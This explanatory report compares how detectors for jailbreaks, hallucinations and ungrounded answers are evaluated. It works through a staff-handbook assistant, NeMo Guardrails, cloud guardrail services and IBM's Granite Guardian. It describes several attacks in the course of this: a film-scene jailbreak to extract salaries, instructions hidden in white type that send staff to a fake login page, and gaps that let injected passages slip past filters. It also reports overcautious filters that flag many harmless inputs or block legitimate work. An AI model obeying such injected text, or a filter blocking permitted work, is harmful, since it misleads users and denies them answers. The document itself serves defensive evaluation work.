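# Separate and combined evaluation of detectors for jailbreaks, hallucination and grounding

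## Three failures and what a detector needs to see

Guardrails are checks that developers place outside a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to inspect the text going into or out of the model. A guardrail can block, change or flag that text. Most guardrails contain a detector, a classifier that scores text for one kind of failure. *BELLS* (Dorn, Variengien and colleagues, 2024) treats detecting failures as anomaly detection, because failures are rare among harmless traffic and nobody can list all their forms in advance.

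A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a model produce what its rules forbid. A hallucination is a statement by the model that is false or has no basis. When a model answers from supplied documents, its answer is grounded if the documents support every claim in it. A single application can face jailbreaks, hallucinations and ungrounded answers, so a single detector, or at least a single score, is appealing. Whether to use one detector and whether to report one score are separate questions, and both depend on what the detectors have to look at.

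### The staff handbook

Suppose a company assistant answers employees' questions from the staff handbook. It uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). For each question, the software searches the handbook and adds the best-matching passages to the model's prompt along with the question. One passage gives full-time staff 25 days of annual leave plus public holidays. The company has instructed the assistant never to disclose what anyone earns.

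An employee who openly asks an assistant for her manager's salary is making a forbidden request. The request becomes a jailbreak when she asks instead for a film scene in which a payroll clerk reads the salary list aloud. *Granite Guardian* (Padhi, Nagireddy and colleagues, 2024), which presents a family of detectors built at IBM, defines jailbreaking as "deliberate circumvention" of a system's safeguards. The label applies to the prompt, even if the assistant refuses to comply. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) interprets its detection rates as attack prompts caught, not harm prevented. In a manual check of 40 completions that an automated judge had marked as harmful, only 3 met a stricter standard of actionable harm.

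Hostile text can also arrive through the documents. In indirect prompt injection, someone hides instructions in a document or tool result to redirect the model that reads it. For example, someone with editing rights could add a line in tiny white type to the leave page, telling the assistant to send staff to a fake login site. Every employee who asked about leave would then trigger the attack with an innocent question. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy for the US standards institute NIST, lists such attacks separately from attacks through the user's own prompt. A jailbreak detector that reads only the employee's question cannot catch them.

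Hallucination can happen without an attacker. For example, an employee asks about parental leave, the search returns nothing useful, and the assistant confidently describes a 16-week entitlement that does not exist.

An answer is grounded only if the fetched passages support every claim in it. An answer that gives the 25 days correctly but adds that unused days roll over until June is ungrounded if the passages do not mention roll-over. Padhi and colleagues give a harder example. Their passage is about Andy Warhol's film *Eat*, which Jonas Mekas first showed on July 16, 1964, and it also gives Mekas's dates of birth and death. The ungrounded answer gives the date of the showing as December 24, 1922, which is Mekas's date of birth. Because that date appears in the passage, a detector that only matched words against the source would miss the error.

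### Supported is not the same as true

Suppose the company raised annual leave to 27 days in January but nobody updated the handbook, and the assistant answers "25 days". This answer is false, but it is grounded because the passage supports it, so a groundedness detector is correct to pass it.

Now suppose an employee asks how the company's leave compares with the legal minimum in Britain. The fetched passages do not touch on the law, but the model learned in training that the minimum is 5.6 weeks, and answers accordingly. The answer is true and the documents do not support it, so a groundedness detector should flag it and a hallucination detector should not. (A lucky guess would be different. It would be true but without any basis, and so a hallucination as well as ungrounded.)

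Two examples in *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji et al., 2025) show that whether an answer counts as a hallucination depends on the definition. In the first, a document says the 2024 Summer Games took place on Mars, the user asks where they took place according to the document, and the model answers Paris. In the second, a model whose training data ends in September 2023 names Tokyo as the latest host city. *HalluLens* defines hallucination as inconsistency with the input or the training data, and treats factual correctness as a separate problem. By that definition, the Paris answer is a hallucination even though it is true, and the Tokyo answer is not a hallucination, only out of date. By the definition given earlier, the Paris answer is ungrounded but not a hallucination, while the Tokyo answer is a hallucination because it is false.

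Other papers divide these failures differently. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) uses "factuality hallucination" for conflicts with world knowledge and "faithfulness hallucination" for conflicts with the instructions, the examples in the prompt or the preceding text. The second category includes most of what others call grounding failures. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) finds so many overlapping schemes in the literature that it regards the categories as still being developed. Two products sold as hallucination detectors may therefore detect different failures, so a buyer has to find out what the people who labelled the test data compared the answers with.

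### What each detector has to read

| Detector | Must read | What a positive label means | Is someone trying to defeat it? | Typical response to an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | The prompt | Someone is trying to get round the model's rules | Yes | Refuse |
| Hallucination | The answer, the question and outside facts | A claim is false or has no basis | Usually not | Add a warning, or regenerate |
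| Groundedness | The answer and the supplied documents | The documents do not support some claim | Usually not | Regenerate from the documents |

A groundedness detector can work without outside facts. *HAD* (2025), which presents detection models built on a taxonomy of hallucinations, describes faithfulness errors as ones that a judge can find from the input and the output alone. A hallucination detector needs an authority beyond the conversation, because the supplied document may itself be wrong. Bang and colleagues point out that this authority can be hard to define and at times controversial. In the handbook case, it would be whoever in the personnel department knows about the January change.

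The inputs a detector needs also determine when it can run. A jailbreak detector needs only the prompt, so it can stop a request before the model generates any text, while a groundedness detector has to wait for an answer.

A test result is less reliable when the detector faces an opponent. If the assistant refuses the film scene, the employee can try a poem, then a crossword clue. An attack that someone adjusts in response to the defence is an adaptive attack, and a detector that catches everything on a fixed list of old jailbreaks may still fail against one. Misreadings of the handbook do not adapt to the detector. Vassilev and colleagues make the same distinction, excluding from their taxonomy design flaws that cause failures without an adversary, "such as inaccuracy". The two kinds of failure can overlap, since an attacker could plant a false passage in the handbook. A groundedness detector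 would then pass the false answer, correctly by its own definition, because the answer matches the handbook.

The harm from a false alarm depends on the response it triggers. When a detector in front of the model blocks a prompt, the prompt never reaches the model. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) contrasts this with a refusal by the model itself, from which a user can sometimes recover by rephrasing. A false jailbreak alarm therefore leaves an employee without her answer, while a false groundedness alarm may only delay it by the few seconds a second attempt takes. The same false alarm rate is unlikely to suit both detectors.

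### Hits and false alarms in a thousand prompts

Suppose the assistant receives 1,000 prompts, of which 20 are jailbreaks, and a detector produces these counts:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Harmless prompts | 49 | 931 | 980 |

Recall is the share of real failures that the detector flags, 16 of 20, or 80%. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless cases that it flags, 49 of 980, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are real failures, 16 of 65, or about 25%. About three in four flagged cases are therefore harmless, even though the recall and FPR both seem reasonable.

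The cause is the base rate, the share of the detector's traffic that contains the failure, which is 2% here. With the same recall and false positive rate, precision would be 94% on a test set in which half the prompts were jailbreaks, and under 2% with one jailbreak per thousand prompts. Changing only the mix of prompts changes precision but not recall or the false positive rate, so a precision figure means little without the base rate.

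Accuracy, the share of all cases that the detector gets right, is an even worse guide. The detector above gets 947 of 1,000 right, but one that never flagged anything would get 980 right and catch no jailbreaks. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) gives the same warning about records in which non-risky cases dominate. Many papers report the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is 0.38 for the detector above. F1 ignores the harmless prompts that a detector rightly lets through, so a detector can't score well by flagging nothing, but like precision, it depends on the base rate.

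All these figures depend on a threshold, the score above which the detector raises an alarm. Lowering it catches more jailbreaks but annoys more employees with false alarms. A common way to set it is to start from the false positive rate the operator can tolerate. Tehabsim and colleagues score a batch of harmless prompts and put the threshold where only 5% of them lie above it. The rate stays near 5% only if the batch resembles the real traffic. When they set the threshold for one detector on 200 tidy instructions from a public dataset and then ran it on prompts from real users of a chatbot, the false positive rate was between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on the language model. A company would do better to set the threshold using its own employees' questions, including those with typos.

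### When a good ranking catches nothing

AUC, also written AUROC, is the probability that a detector scores a random failure above a random harmless case. A detector that guesses gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. AUC involves no threshold, and that makes it handy for comparing detectors whose makers chose different ones. (It does require scores. *Poly-Guard* (2025), a test of 19 guardrail models, omits score-based measures because several commercial services return only a verdict.)

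However, AUC averages over every possible threshold, including many that no operator would use. A second detector, run on the same 1,000 prompts, might give all 20 jailbreaks the same score, with 59 harmless prompts scoring higher and 921 lower. Its AUC would be 921/980, or 0.94. But an operator who allows false alarms on at most 5% of harmless prompts can flag only 49 of them, so the threshold must be above the jailbreaks' score, and recall is zero.

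If the four jailbreaks missed by the detector in the table scored below every harmless prompt, its AUC could be no higher than 0.80. It would still catch 16 of 20 jailbreaks at the same false positive rate, while the detector with the higher AUC catches none. Anyone choosing by AUC would therefore choose the worse detector for that false positive rate.

Something close to this happens in practice. Tehabsim and colleagues tested a detector that tracks a prompt's representation through the layers of a language model. On Llama-3, an open model from Meta, the detector had an AUC of 0.918 for a family of attacks that append a specially constructed suffix to a harmful request. At a threshold meant to allow 5% false positives, it caught 0.2% of these attacks. On the older Llama-2, the AUC for the same family was 0.942 and recall was 11.4%, but recall jumped to 100% when the false positive rate rose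 from 5.4% to 7.6%. Low recall at a fixed false positive rate can therefore rise sharply at a slightly higher one, so it helps to check recall on both sides of the chosen threshold. When the allowed false positive rate was cut to 1%, none of the tested detectors that rely on a model's internal signals averaged more than 41.6% recall over twelve attack families, although the best average AUC was 0.962.

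The ranking of detectors can also change with the metric. On pooled datasets of harmful content, Padhi and colleagues report an AUC of 0.871 for their larger model and 0.826 for Meta's similarly sized Llama Guard 3. But at a false positive rate of 1%, Llama Guard 3 has the higher recall, 32.0% against 29.0%.

The acceptable false positive rate depends on traffic. A system that screens everything sees far more harmless inputs than attacks, so *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026), a re-evaluation of prompt-injection detectors, treats recall at a 1% false positive rate as the figure that matters. The paper also notes that its own results overstate the detectors' performance, because it picks the threshold on the same harmless data that it then tests on. For a groundedness check that only triggers a rewrite, an operator might reasonably accept a rate of 5% or 10%, and AUC would then be a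 less misleading summary.

### Four things "combined" can mean

Proposals to combine detectors often don't specify what the detectors would share. Dorn and colleagues distinguish a safeguard's generality across inputs from its generality across the failures it can report, and this distinction needs to be developed further.

The company might use one model for all the tasks, as Padhi and colleagues do. Each call gives their model a definition of one risk, and the model outputs yes or no. The calls share almost nothing besides the model, since the jailbreak call contains the user's prompt and the groundedness call contains the documents and the answer.

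A system might instead give the detector the question, the passages and the answer together as one input. The detector could still return three separate labels, but it would have to wait for the answer before judging the prompt, and the part that judges grounding would also read a jailbreaker's text.

The detector might instead give one score for any failure, with a single threshold. The operator then cannot be strict about salaries and relaxed about roll-over days. The operator also cannot tell from a high score whether to refuse, regenerate or add a warning.

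Finally, several detectors can keep their own models, inputs and thresholds but share one alarm, which sounds if any of them fires. The operator can still look up which detector fired. The joint alarm includes the false alarms of every detector, and how much harm these do depends on the different base rates of the failures.

None of these arrangements requires reporting a pooled score, a single performance figure computed over several kinds of failure. If a test set holds 900 ungrounded answers and 100 jailbreaks, a detector that flags 95% of the ungrounded answers and 20% of the jailbreaks has a pooled recall of 87.5%, which doesn't show that it misses four in five jailbreaks. If the test cases are labeled separately for each failure, an evaluator can calculate recall and false positive rate for each one, even for a detector that outputs only one score.

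*BELLS-O* (2026) compares general-purpose and specialised detectors, and their ranking changes with the task. General-purpose systems had the higher median detection rate on three of four jailbreak datasets. Two specialised detectors did best on prompt injection, catching 92.1% and 95.6% of attacks with false positive rates of 0.3% and 14.4% respectively, while no general-purpose system caught more than 69.2%.

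## How NeMo Guardrails and cloud services check each failure separately

NeMo Guardrails is a free toolkit from NVIDIA that sits between the user and the language model. Developers use it to set up checks, which NVIDIA calls rails, on what passes in each direction. NVIDIA publishes the code and the prompts, so anyone can see what each check reads and what it does afterwards.

### One question through NeMo Guardrails

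Suppose the company runs its assistant behind NeMo Guardrails, and an employee asks whether unused leave rolls over. *NeMo Guardrails* (Rebedea, Dinu and colleagues, 2023) describes an input rail that first asks a language model whether her question would make a model break its moderation policies. If the reply is yes, the paper's sample rule withholds the assistant's answer and tells her that her message breaks the policy.

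The software then searches the handbook. According to the software directory AI Tools Atlas, retrieval rails can reject or alter the retrieved passages before they go into the prompt. A developer could write a rail that removes the line in white type on the leave page.

After the model writes an answer, a fact-checking rail prompts a language model to ignore outside knowledge and judge whether the passages support the answer. If they do not, the sample rule replaces the answer with a statement that the answer is unknown. An output rail also checks whether the answer is legal, ethical and harmless.

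NeMo Guardrails has a hallucination rail for questions that involve no documents. It puts the same question to the model several times, at a setting that makes the answers vary, and checks whether one answer agrees with the rest. Disagreement suggests that the answer is made up. This check needs no outside facts, but it cannot catch a mistake that the model makes every time. The sample rule keeps the answer and adds a warning that it may be wrong.

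A single language model, such as Granite Guardian, can run all of these checks. The checks still differ in their input, the question the model answers, and what happens after an alarm.

### Three tests with three measures

Rebedea and colleagues tested the moderation rails on 100 ordinary requests and 100 prompts that people had written to provoke harmful answers. Without rails, OpenAI's now outdated text-davinci-003 blocked 24% of the harmful prompts. With the input rail, the system blocked 87% of them, along with 3% of the ordinary requests. Adding the output rail raised these figures to 97% and 5%.

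The fact-checking test used MS MARCO, a public dataset of questions, passages and answers. A model rewrote correct answers into similar ones that the passages did not support, and the test set contained equal numbers of both kinds. The rail classified about 80% of the answers correctly.

The NeMo Guardrails paper tests for hallucinations with 20 questions that have a false premise, including one about the founding date of an undersea city in the Gulf of Mexico. Any reply that did not deflect the question counted as a failure. GPT-3.5 Turbo deflected or hedged on 65% of the questions by itself, and the hallucination rail raised this to 95%.

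These numbers don't show that the hallucination rail works better than the fact-checking rail. The 80% is accuracy on a balanced set, so it counts false alarms as errors. The 95% is closer to recall. None of the 20 questions had a correct answer, so the test couldn't measure false positives, and a rail that flagged every answer would have scored 100%.

*Evaluate NeMo Guardrails Library Performance*, part of NVIDIA's current documentation, describes tools that still test each type of rail "individually". Its results date from June 2023 to March 2024. It now gives 90% for the hallucination rail with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which differs from the earlier figure by one question in 20.

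The newer fact-checking results are more informative because NVIDIA reports grounded and ungrounded answers separately, with 100 of each. GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct accepted 92% of the grounded answers and caught 69% of the ungrounded ones, while text-davinci-003 accepted 70% and caught 93%. Their overall accuracies are almost the same, at 80.5% and 81.5%, but text-davinci-003 wrongly flagged 30% of the grounded answers, compared with 8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct.

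NVIDIA also compared a self-check prompt with Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, on 10,165 user inputs, of which 7.2% were harmful. The self-check had 85% recall and 16% precision, compared with 44% recall and 67% precision for Llama Guard. The accuracy NVIDIA reports implies that the self-check flagged about 35% of the harmless inputs, and NVIDIA calls its behaviour overly defensive. In *Guardrails Library*, NVIDIA warns developers to treat its example prompts only as a starting point.

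### Microsoft, Amazon and OpenAI

The large cloud and AI companies also offer separate checks for attacks and unsupported answers. Microsoft offers Prompt Shields for attacks and another check, described in *Groundedness detection*, for unsupported answers. Amazon Web Services describes its two checks in *Detect prompt attacks with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* and *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses*. OpenAI's Guardrails library has separate pages for *Jailbreak Detection* and *Hallucination Detection*.

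| Check | Reads | Returns | What the operator can adjust | Published AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, attacks | The prompt, documents and tool responses | Whether it detected an attack and whether it filtered it | Where to scan; annotate or block | None |
| Microsoft, grounding | The answer, the sources and, for question answering, the question | Grounded or not; optionally an explanation or a corrected text | Subject area, type of task, speed | None |
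| Amazon, attacks | The user's input | Whether it detected an attack | Strength (none, low, medium, high); block or report | None |
| Amazon, grounding | The answer, the sources and the question | A grounding score and a relevance score | A threshold from 0 to 0.99 for each score; block or report | None |
| OpenAI, jailbreaks | The conversation, by default up to ten turns | A verdict and a confidence from 0 to 1 | Confidence threshold (0.7 in the example); which model does the checking | 0.813 to 0.999, depending on the model |
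| OpenAI, hallucination | The answer and a store of documents | A verdict and a confidence from 0 to 1 | Confidence threshold (0.7 suggested); which model does the checking | 0.854 to 0.934, depending on the model |

AWS and Microsoft use terms differently. AWS uses "prompt injection" for a user's attempt to override the developer's instructions, such as telling a banking assistant that it is now a chef. Microsoft calls hidden instructions in documents "document attacks" and checks for them separately from attacks in the user's prompt. AWS announced in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces tiers for content filters and denied topics* (2025) that its newer filter distinguishes jailbreaks from prompt injection internally, but the operator still sets one strength for all prompt attacks.

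The meaning of "hallucination" varies just as much. AWS treats an answer as a hallucination if it scores below the threshold for either grounding or relevance. Suppose the source names the capitals of the UK and Japan, the user asks about Japan, and the model replies that the capital of the UK is London. This reply is true and grounded, but AWS would give it a low relevance score and so could treat it as a hallucination. OpenAI's hallucination check flags claims that the stored documents contradict or do not support, so it is a groundedness check. However, it runs its own search of those documents and could find a handbook page that the assistant's search missed.

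OpenAI is the only one of the three to publish accuracy figures with its documentation. It tested jailbreak detection on 4,000 conversations, half of them attacks. The default model, GPT-4.1 mini, has an AUC of 0.928 but catches no attacks at a false positive rate of 1%, probably because it gives many conversations the same high confidence. When it catches 90% of attacks, its precision is 96.8%, which implies a false positive rate of about 3%. At the same error rates, its precision on the company's thousand prompts would be about 38%, because only 20 of them are jailbreaks.

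The hallucination test checked 300 statements, half of them unsupported, against 15 financial filings from Microsoft, Oracle and Ford. The models rank in nearly the reverse order from the jailbreak test. GPT-5 mini has the highest AUC on hallucinations (0.934) and the lowest on jailbreaks (0.813), while GPT-4.1 has the highest on jailbreaks (0.999) but only 0.870 on hallucinations. An operator who used one of these models for both checks would therefore lose accuracy on at least one check. Some of the smaller gaps could be due to chance, since the test had only 300 statements, and OpenAI's newest models might rank differently.

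Hallucination detection also tends to be worse when a company has more text to search. When OpenAI enlarged the document store from 1 MB to 105 MB, the default model's AUC for detecting hallucinations fell from 0.914 to 0.802.

### Reasons for keeping the checks apart

One reason the companies give for separate checks is timing. AWS can run its grounding check only on the output, while Rebedea and colleagues want the input rail to catch malicious messages before they reach the dialogue system.

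Developers used to ask a general language model whether an answer was grounded. Microsoft says this missed too many ungrounded claims, so it built a specialised model that judges whether a source supports a claim, contradicts it or does neither. NVIDIA's results only partly support this argument. The better of two specialised models in its fact-checking test was right 88.5% of the time, against 92.5% for Google's general-purpose Gemini 1.0 Pro. But the specialised model took 46 milliseconds per fact, not counting network delays, and Gemini took 705.

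AWS says that a financial application may need a stricter grounding check because its users tolerate fewer inaccuracies. This is a reason to vary settings between applications, and a natural inference is that a single application also needs different settings for jailbreaks and for ungrounded answers. AWS's controls allow this. Operators can set a strength for prompt attacks separately from the strengths for hate or violence, and the grounding check has its own numerical thresholds.

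The two failures also have different remedies. According to Microsoft, most ungrounded answers contain some grounded material, so its check flags the unsupported parts and can rewrite them from the sources. A similar repair is hard to imagine for a jailbreak, where the usual aim is to stop the request. Rewriting would introduce an error if the source were wrong, for example if the assistant correctly said 27 days while the handbook still listed 25. Microsoft advises customers to keep their sources accurate and up to date.

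Different teams within a company may also own the two checks. In *Announcing new tools in Azure AI*, Microsoft treats prompt attacks as a security risk and unsubstantiated answers as a quality and reliability issue. OpenAI's overview of its *Guardrails* library lists jailbreak detection under "content safety" and hallucination detection under "content quality". Neither company says that separate teams should run the checks, but a security team would plausibly want control of the jailbreak check, and the editors of a staff handbook would plausibly want control of the hallucination check.

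Administrators of the workplace chat service Slack can set its content safety filters to "None", which removes the default filter against prompt attacks but leaves all other guardrails on, including the thresholds for preventing hallucinations. Slack offers this setting partly because the filters can block legitimate work, such as searching for security information. If a single setting controlled every guardrail, an administrator who needed those searches would also have to give up the protection against hallucinations. Separate settings can also save money, because AWS does not charge for the grounding check when a customer disables it, according to *GuardrailContextualGroundingFilter*.

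### Extra calls, delays and gaps

With NeMo's self-checks, the question about leave takes at least four model calls: the input check, the answer, the fact check and the output check. For a question without documents, a hallucination rail can replace the fact check. It generates two more answers and compares all three. Rebedea and colleagues report that the toolkit's dialogue management, whose three steps must run in sequence, makes a reply take about three times as long and cost about three times as much as an ordinary call.

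OpenAI's default jailbreak check takes a median of 1.5 seconds. Its default hallucination check takes 7.1 seconds, and one in twenty runs takes more than 43 seconds. An operator could hide the jailbreak check's delay by checking the prompt while the model writes its answer. The hallucination check's delay is harder to hide because that check has to wait for the answer. Some services stream the text to users as the model produces it, which weakens any check that needs the whole answer. AWS warns that a streamed answer can reach the user in full before its check marks the answer as irrelevant.

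Some failures get past every check because each check covers only part of the traffic. AWS has developers label the handbook passages as the grounding source and the employee's question as the query. Its prompt-attack filter then skips both, unless the developer adds a second label that includes them. If the developer forgets, the filter won't check the white line about the fake login site. The grounding check wouldn't catch the attack either, because an answer that sent the employee to the fake site would match the passage.

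A check can also fail without anyone noticing. If the model behind OpenAI's hallucination check returns a malformed reply, the software reports an error but does not flag the answer. An operator who looks only at the flags would think the answer had passed.

Other gaps come from how the checks are defined. OpenAI's jailbreak check looks for manipulation, and another version of the *Jailbreak Detection* page tells developers to use a separate moderation check for plainly harmful requests. An employee who openly asks for her manager's salary isn't manipulating the assistant, and a general moderation filter is unlikely to flag the question as harmful. Her request could pass both checks, leaving only the assistant's own instructions to stop it. Testing each check on its own examples would not reveal this gap. In OpenAI's evaluation tool, the label on each test case names the guardrail that should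 fire, so OpenAI would have to decide which guardrail should catch the salary request before adding it as a test case.

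## How Granite Guardian puts separate questions to one model

Microsoft trained a specialised model to judge whether answers are grounded. IBM instead trained a single model, Granite Guardian, to judge jailbreaks, groundedness and eight other risks, one at a time. NVIDIA's *Granite Guardian 3.0 8B* (2024) dates the first release to October 2024. That release came in two sizes, with about 2 billion and 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Padhi and colleagues made both by further training IBM's Granite 3.0 chat models on labelled examples.

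### One definition per call

Software builds each prompt to Granite Guardian from a template. The prompt first describes the model as a safety agent and identifies the message to judge. It then gives the texts, each marked with its role, and after them the definition of one risk. It ends with the question of whether the message is harmful under that definition, which the model must answer with Yes or No.

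For a question to the staff handbook assistant, four of the ten risks matter most:

| Risk | Text to judge | Other text in the call |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaking | The employee's message | None |
| Context relevance (do the passages help with the question?) | The passages | The employee's message |
| Groundedness | The answer | The passages |
| Answer relevance (does the answer address the question?) | The answer | The employee's message |

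Sharing a model saves memory, because the company can host one model instead of four, but checking all four risks still takes four calls.

Granite Guardian's groundedness call leaves out the user's question. Suppose an employee asks whether unused leave rolls over and the assistant replies, "Yes, until June." Granite Guardian has to judge whether the passages support those three words without the question that gives them meaning. Microsoft's check avoids this problem by including the question. Granite Guardian's answer relevance call includes the question but not the passages.

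The jailbreak call contains the employee's message but not the company's rules, so the model has no information that salaries are secret. It might flag the film scene about the payroll clerk as a trick, but only from its wording. A developer could add a custom definition, such as "the message seeks another person's pay". Padhi and colleagues designed the template to accept new definitions, though they warn that custom ones need testing.

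None of the ten definitions covers instructions hidden in a document. The jailbreak call doesn't include the passages, and the context relevance call would pass the leave page with the white line, because the page is still relevant to a question about leave.

### Turning Yes and No into a score

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. Granite Guardian's verdict is the first token it writes. To get a score as well, Padhi and colleagues look at the 20 most probable first tokens and add up the probabilities of all the variants of "yes", such as those with and without a capital letter. They do the same for "no":

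S(yes) = sum of exp(LL(t)) over the "yes" tokens t

S(no) = sum of exp(LL(t)) over the "no" tokens t

LL(t) is the logarithm of a token's probability, so exp(LL(t)) is the probability itself. They then take the logarithms of the two sums and apply a softmax, a standard function that turns a set of numbers into shares adding up to 1. The logarithms cancel out, which leaves a simple ratio:

risk = S(yes) / (S(yes) + S(no))

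Suppose the model gives "No" a probability of 0.40, "Yes" 0.35 and "yes" 0.20, with the remaining 0.05 on other words. The risk score is 0.55/0.95, or 0.58. If the formula counted only the capitalised tokens, the score would be 0.35/0.75, or 0.47.

The verdict in this example is No because "No" is the most probable single token, even though the risk score is above one half. An operator therefore has to choose whether to act on the verdict or the score. With the score, the operator can adjust the threshold, and can set a different one for each risk because each risk has its own call.

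A score of 0.58 shows how the model divides its probability between two answers. The share of messages with that score that are really jailbreaks also depends on the base rate, so it need not be 58%.

### Where the training examples came from

Padhi and colleagues took opening messages from HH-RLHF, a public collection of conversations from the AI company Anthropic, and had language models answer them. Three people independently labelled each of the 7,000 resulting pairs of prompt and response. An early version of Granite Guardian then helped select another 1,000 pairs for labelling, where it had assigned nearly equal probabilities to Yes and No.

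The annotators agreed less about jailbreaking (0.725 for prompts and 0.670 for responses) than about any other category of harm (at least 0.817). A likely reason is that jailbreaking depends on intent. One of the paper's examples is a question about how people choose their passwords, which one annotator could read as curiosity and another as a pretext. Responses are even harder to label, since the paper lists jailbreaking as a risk only in prompts.

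Language models wrote many of the remaining examples. Some prompts sound dangerous but are harmless, such as a question about how to smash a ball in tennis. Others began as plainly harmful requests, which a model rewrote using one or three of 24 disguises, such as a historical setting. For jailbreaks, Padhi and colleagues also ran automated attack programs against Mixtral and Granite models and collected the prompts that worked.

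The training data for RAG came from public sets of questions, each with a passage and a correct answer. A language model wrote a different kind of bad example for each RAG risk. In the paper's illustration, the passage describes Peggy Seeger, an American folk singer who has lived in Britain for more than 30 years and was married to the singer Ewan MacColl, born James Henry Miller. The question asks for the nationality of Miller's wife:

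- The correct answer is that she is American.
- An ungrounded answer is that she is British.
- An irrelevant answer is that she has lived in Britain for more than 30 years.
- A question that the passage can't answer is the name of her father.

The labels here come from the instructions given to the model that wrote the examples, so no human has to judge intent. However, the model made these errors on request, and an assistant's spontaneous errors may look different. For example, an assistant might add a true fact about British employment law from memory rather than confuse two details in the passage. The jailbreak data has a similar limit, since attacks that worked on Mixtral and Granite in 2024 may not resemble those that work on newer models.

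In the conference version of the paper, Padhi and colleagues add that they balanced the data across the risks and gave each risk's examples equal weight. They trained for up to seven passes through the data and kept the version with the lowest error on a validation set. If some risks need more training than others, using one stopping point for all of them is a compromise, but the paper doesn't report how performance on each risk changed during training.

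### What an AUC of 0.871 does not measure

In December 2024, Padhi and colleagues reported two main results for the larger model, an AUC of 0.871 on harmful content and 0.854 on groundedness. The harm figure is a single AUC over all the harm datasets pooled, while the groundedness figure is the average of nine AUCs, one per dataset. Averaging the harm results in the same way would give about 0.90.

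The harm test used only the general definition of harm, meaning content that people consider universally harmful. The conference version puts jailbreaking in this category, but jailbreaking fits it poorly. The payroll film scene, for example, could be a jailbreak without being harmful in this sense, because few people would call a list of salaries universally harmful.

Jailbreaks also make up little of the test data. The only dataset in the pool with a jailbreak label is ToxicChat, a collection of real users' messages to a chatbot. Padhi and colleagues count a ToxicChat message as harmful if annotators marked it as toxic or as a jailbreak, which gives 362 harmful messages out of about 4,600 harmful items in the whole pool. A detector that scored all 362 below every other item but ranked everything else perfectly would still have a pooled AUC of 0.92, higher than Granite Guardian's.

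The paper's only separate result for jailbreaks is a recall of 1.0 on the ToxicChat jailbreaks, using the jailbreaking definition. Padhi and colleagues give no false positive rate, so this is weak evidence of how well the model detects jailbreaks.

Some of the labels are also questionable. One part of XSTest, a test of excessive caution, labels every refusal harmless and every compliant answer harmful. Only 103 of its 271 compliant answers respond to harmful requests, which implies that the other 168 respond to harmless ones. A detector that correctly classifies those 168 answers as harmless gets a lower score. Granite Guardian's AUC on this part was 0.786, its lowest on any harm dataset.

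Overlap between training and test data may also have made the results look better. Three of the eight harm benchmarks take prompts directly or indirectly from HH-RLHF, which also supplied training prompts for Granite Guardian, so some test items may resemble its training data. Padhi and colleagues say they did not account for such overlap in the competing models.

### Results at stricter false positive rates

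Appendix D of the paper gives recall at three false positive rates. The last column below shows what precision would be if 2% of traffic were harmful, as in the earlier example of a thousand prompts.

| False positive rate | Granite Guardian 8B, recall | Llama Guard 3 8B, recall | Granite Guardian 8B, precision at a 2% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 67.6% | 64.8% | 12% |
| 1% | 29.0% | 32.0% | 37% |
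| 0.1% | 7.2% | 3.3% | 60% |

At the loosest setting, the model catches about two thirds of the harmful items, but about seven in eight alarms in the example would be false. At the strictest setting, most alarms would be real, but the model would miss 93% of the harmful items.

The models' default settings are hard to compare, because some flag much more than others. Granite Guardian 8B has a recall of 73.5% and a precision of 78.1% when the evaluators use its verdicts directly. Given the mix of test data, these figures imply a false positive rate of about 14%, compared with about 7% for Llama Guard 3, which has a recall of 60.7%. Part of Granite Guardian's higher recall therefore comes from answering Yes more often in general, including on harmless items. The 2-billion-parameter version has slightly higher recall, at 74.7%, but seems to flag about a third of the harmless items.

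### Granite Guardian against specialised grounding models

Granite Guardian did well at judging groundedness in 2024, but a specialised model did better. Padhi and colleagues compared it with three models trained only to judge whether a source supports a text. The nine test datasets came from TRUE, a benchmark of summaries, dialogue replies and paraphrases.

| Model | Parameters | Trained for other risks? | Average AUC |
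|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck | 7 billion | No | 0.873 |
| Granite Guardian 8B | 8 billion | Yes | 0.854 |
| WeCheck | 0.4 billion | No | 0.850 |
| ANLI | 11 billion | No | 0.815 |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 2 billion | Yes | 0.800 |

Granite Guardian 8B had the best AUC on three of the nine datasets and came second on four, but WeCheck's average was within 0.004 of Granite Guardian's with a twentieth of the parameters. That is a strong argument for WeCheck if a company only needs a grounding check. A company that also wants the other nine checks might accept a slightly worse result to run only one model.

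The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training on several risks. MiniCheck starts from a different language model, was trained on different data and splits an answer into claims before judging it. Any of these differences could account for its lead of 0.019. Joint training might have made Granite Guardian worse at judging grounding, or improved it too little to match MiniCheck.

The paper also reports no test results for context relevance or answer relevance. Padhi and colleagues say they focused on harm and groundedness because the other risks did not yet have standard tests.

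### GuardBench does not test hallucination

In 2025, the IBM Research blog post *IBM's safety checkers top a new AI benchmark* described GuardBench as the first independent measure of how well guardrail models detect jailbreaks and "harmful and hallucinated content". If this were right, GuardBench would be an outside test of all three failures, and Granite Guardian would have the best results on it.

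GuardBench, from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, is a collection of 40 safety evaluation datasets (Bassani and Sanchez, 2024). Its public leaderboard groups the results into six columns. Five cover prompts, in English, German, French, Italian and Spanish, and the sixth covers English conversations in which the response may be safe or unsafe. No column covers hallucination or grounding.

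A detector tested with Bassani's *GuardBench* library receives a list of conversations and returns the probability that each one is unsafe. A grounding test would also need to give the detector source documents and have it check whether they support the answer.

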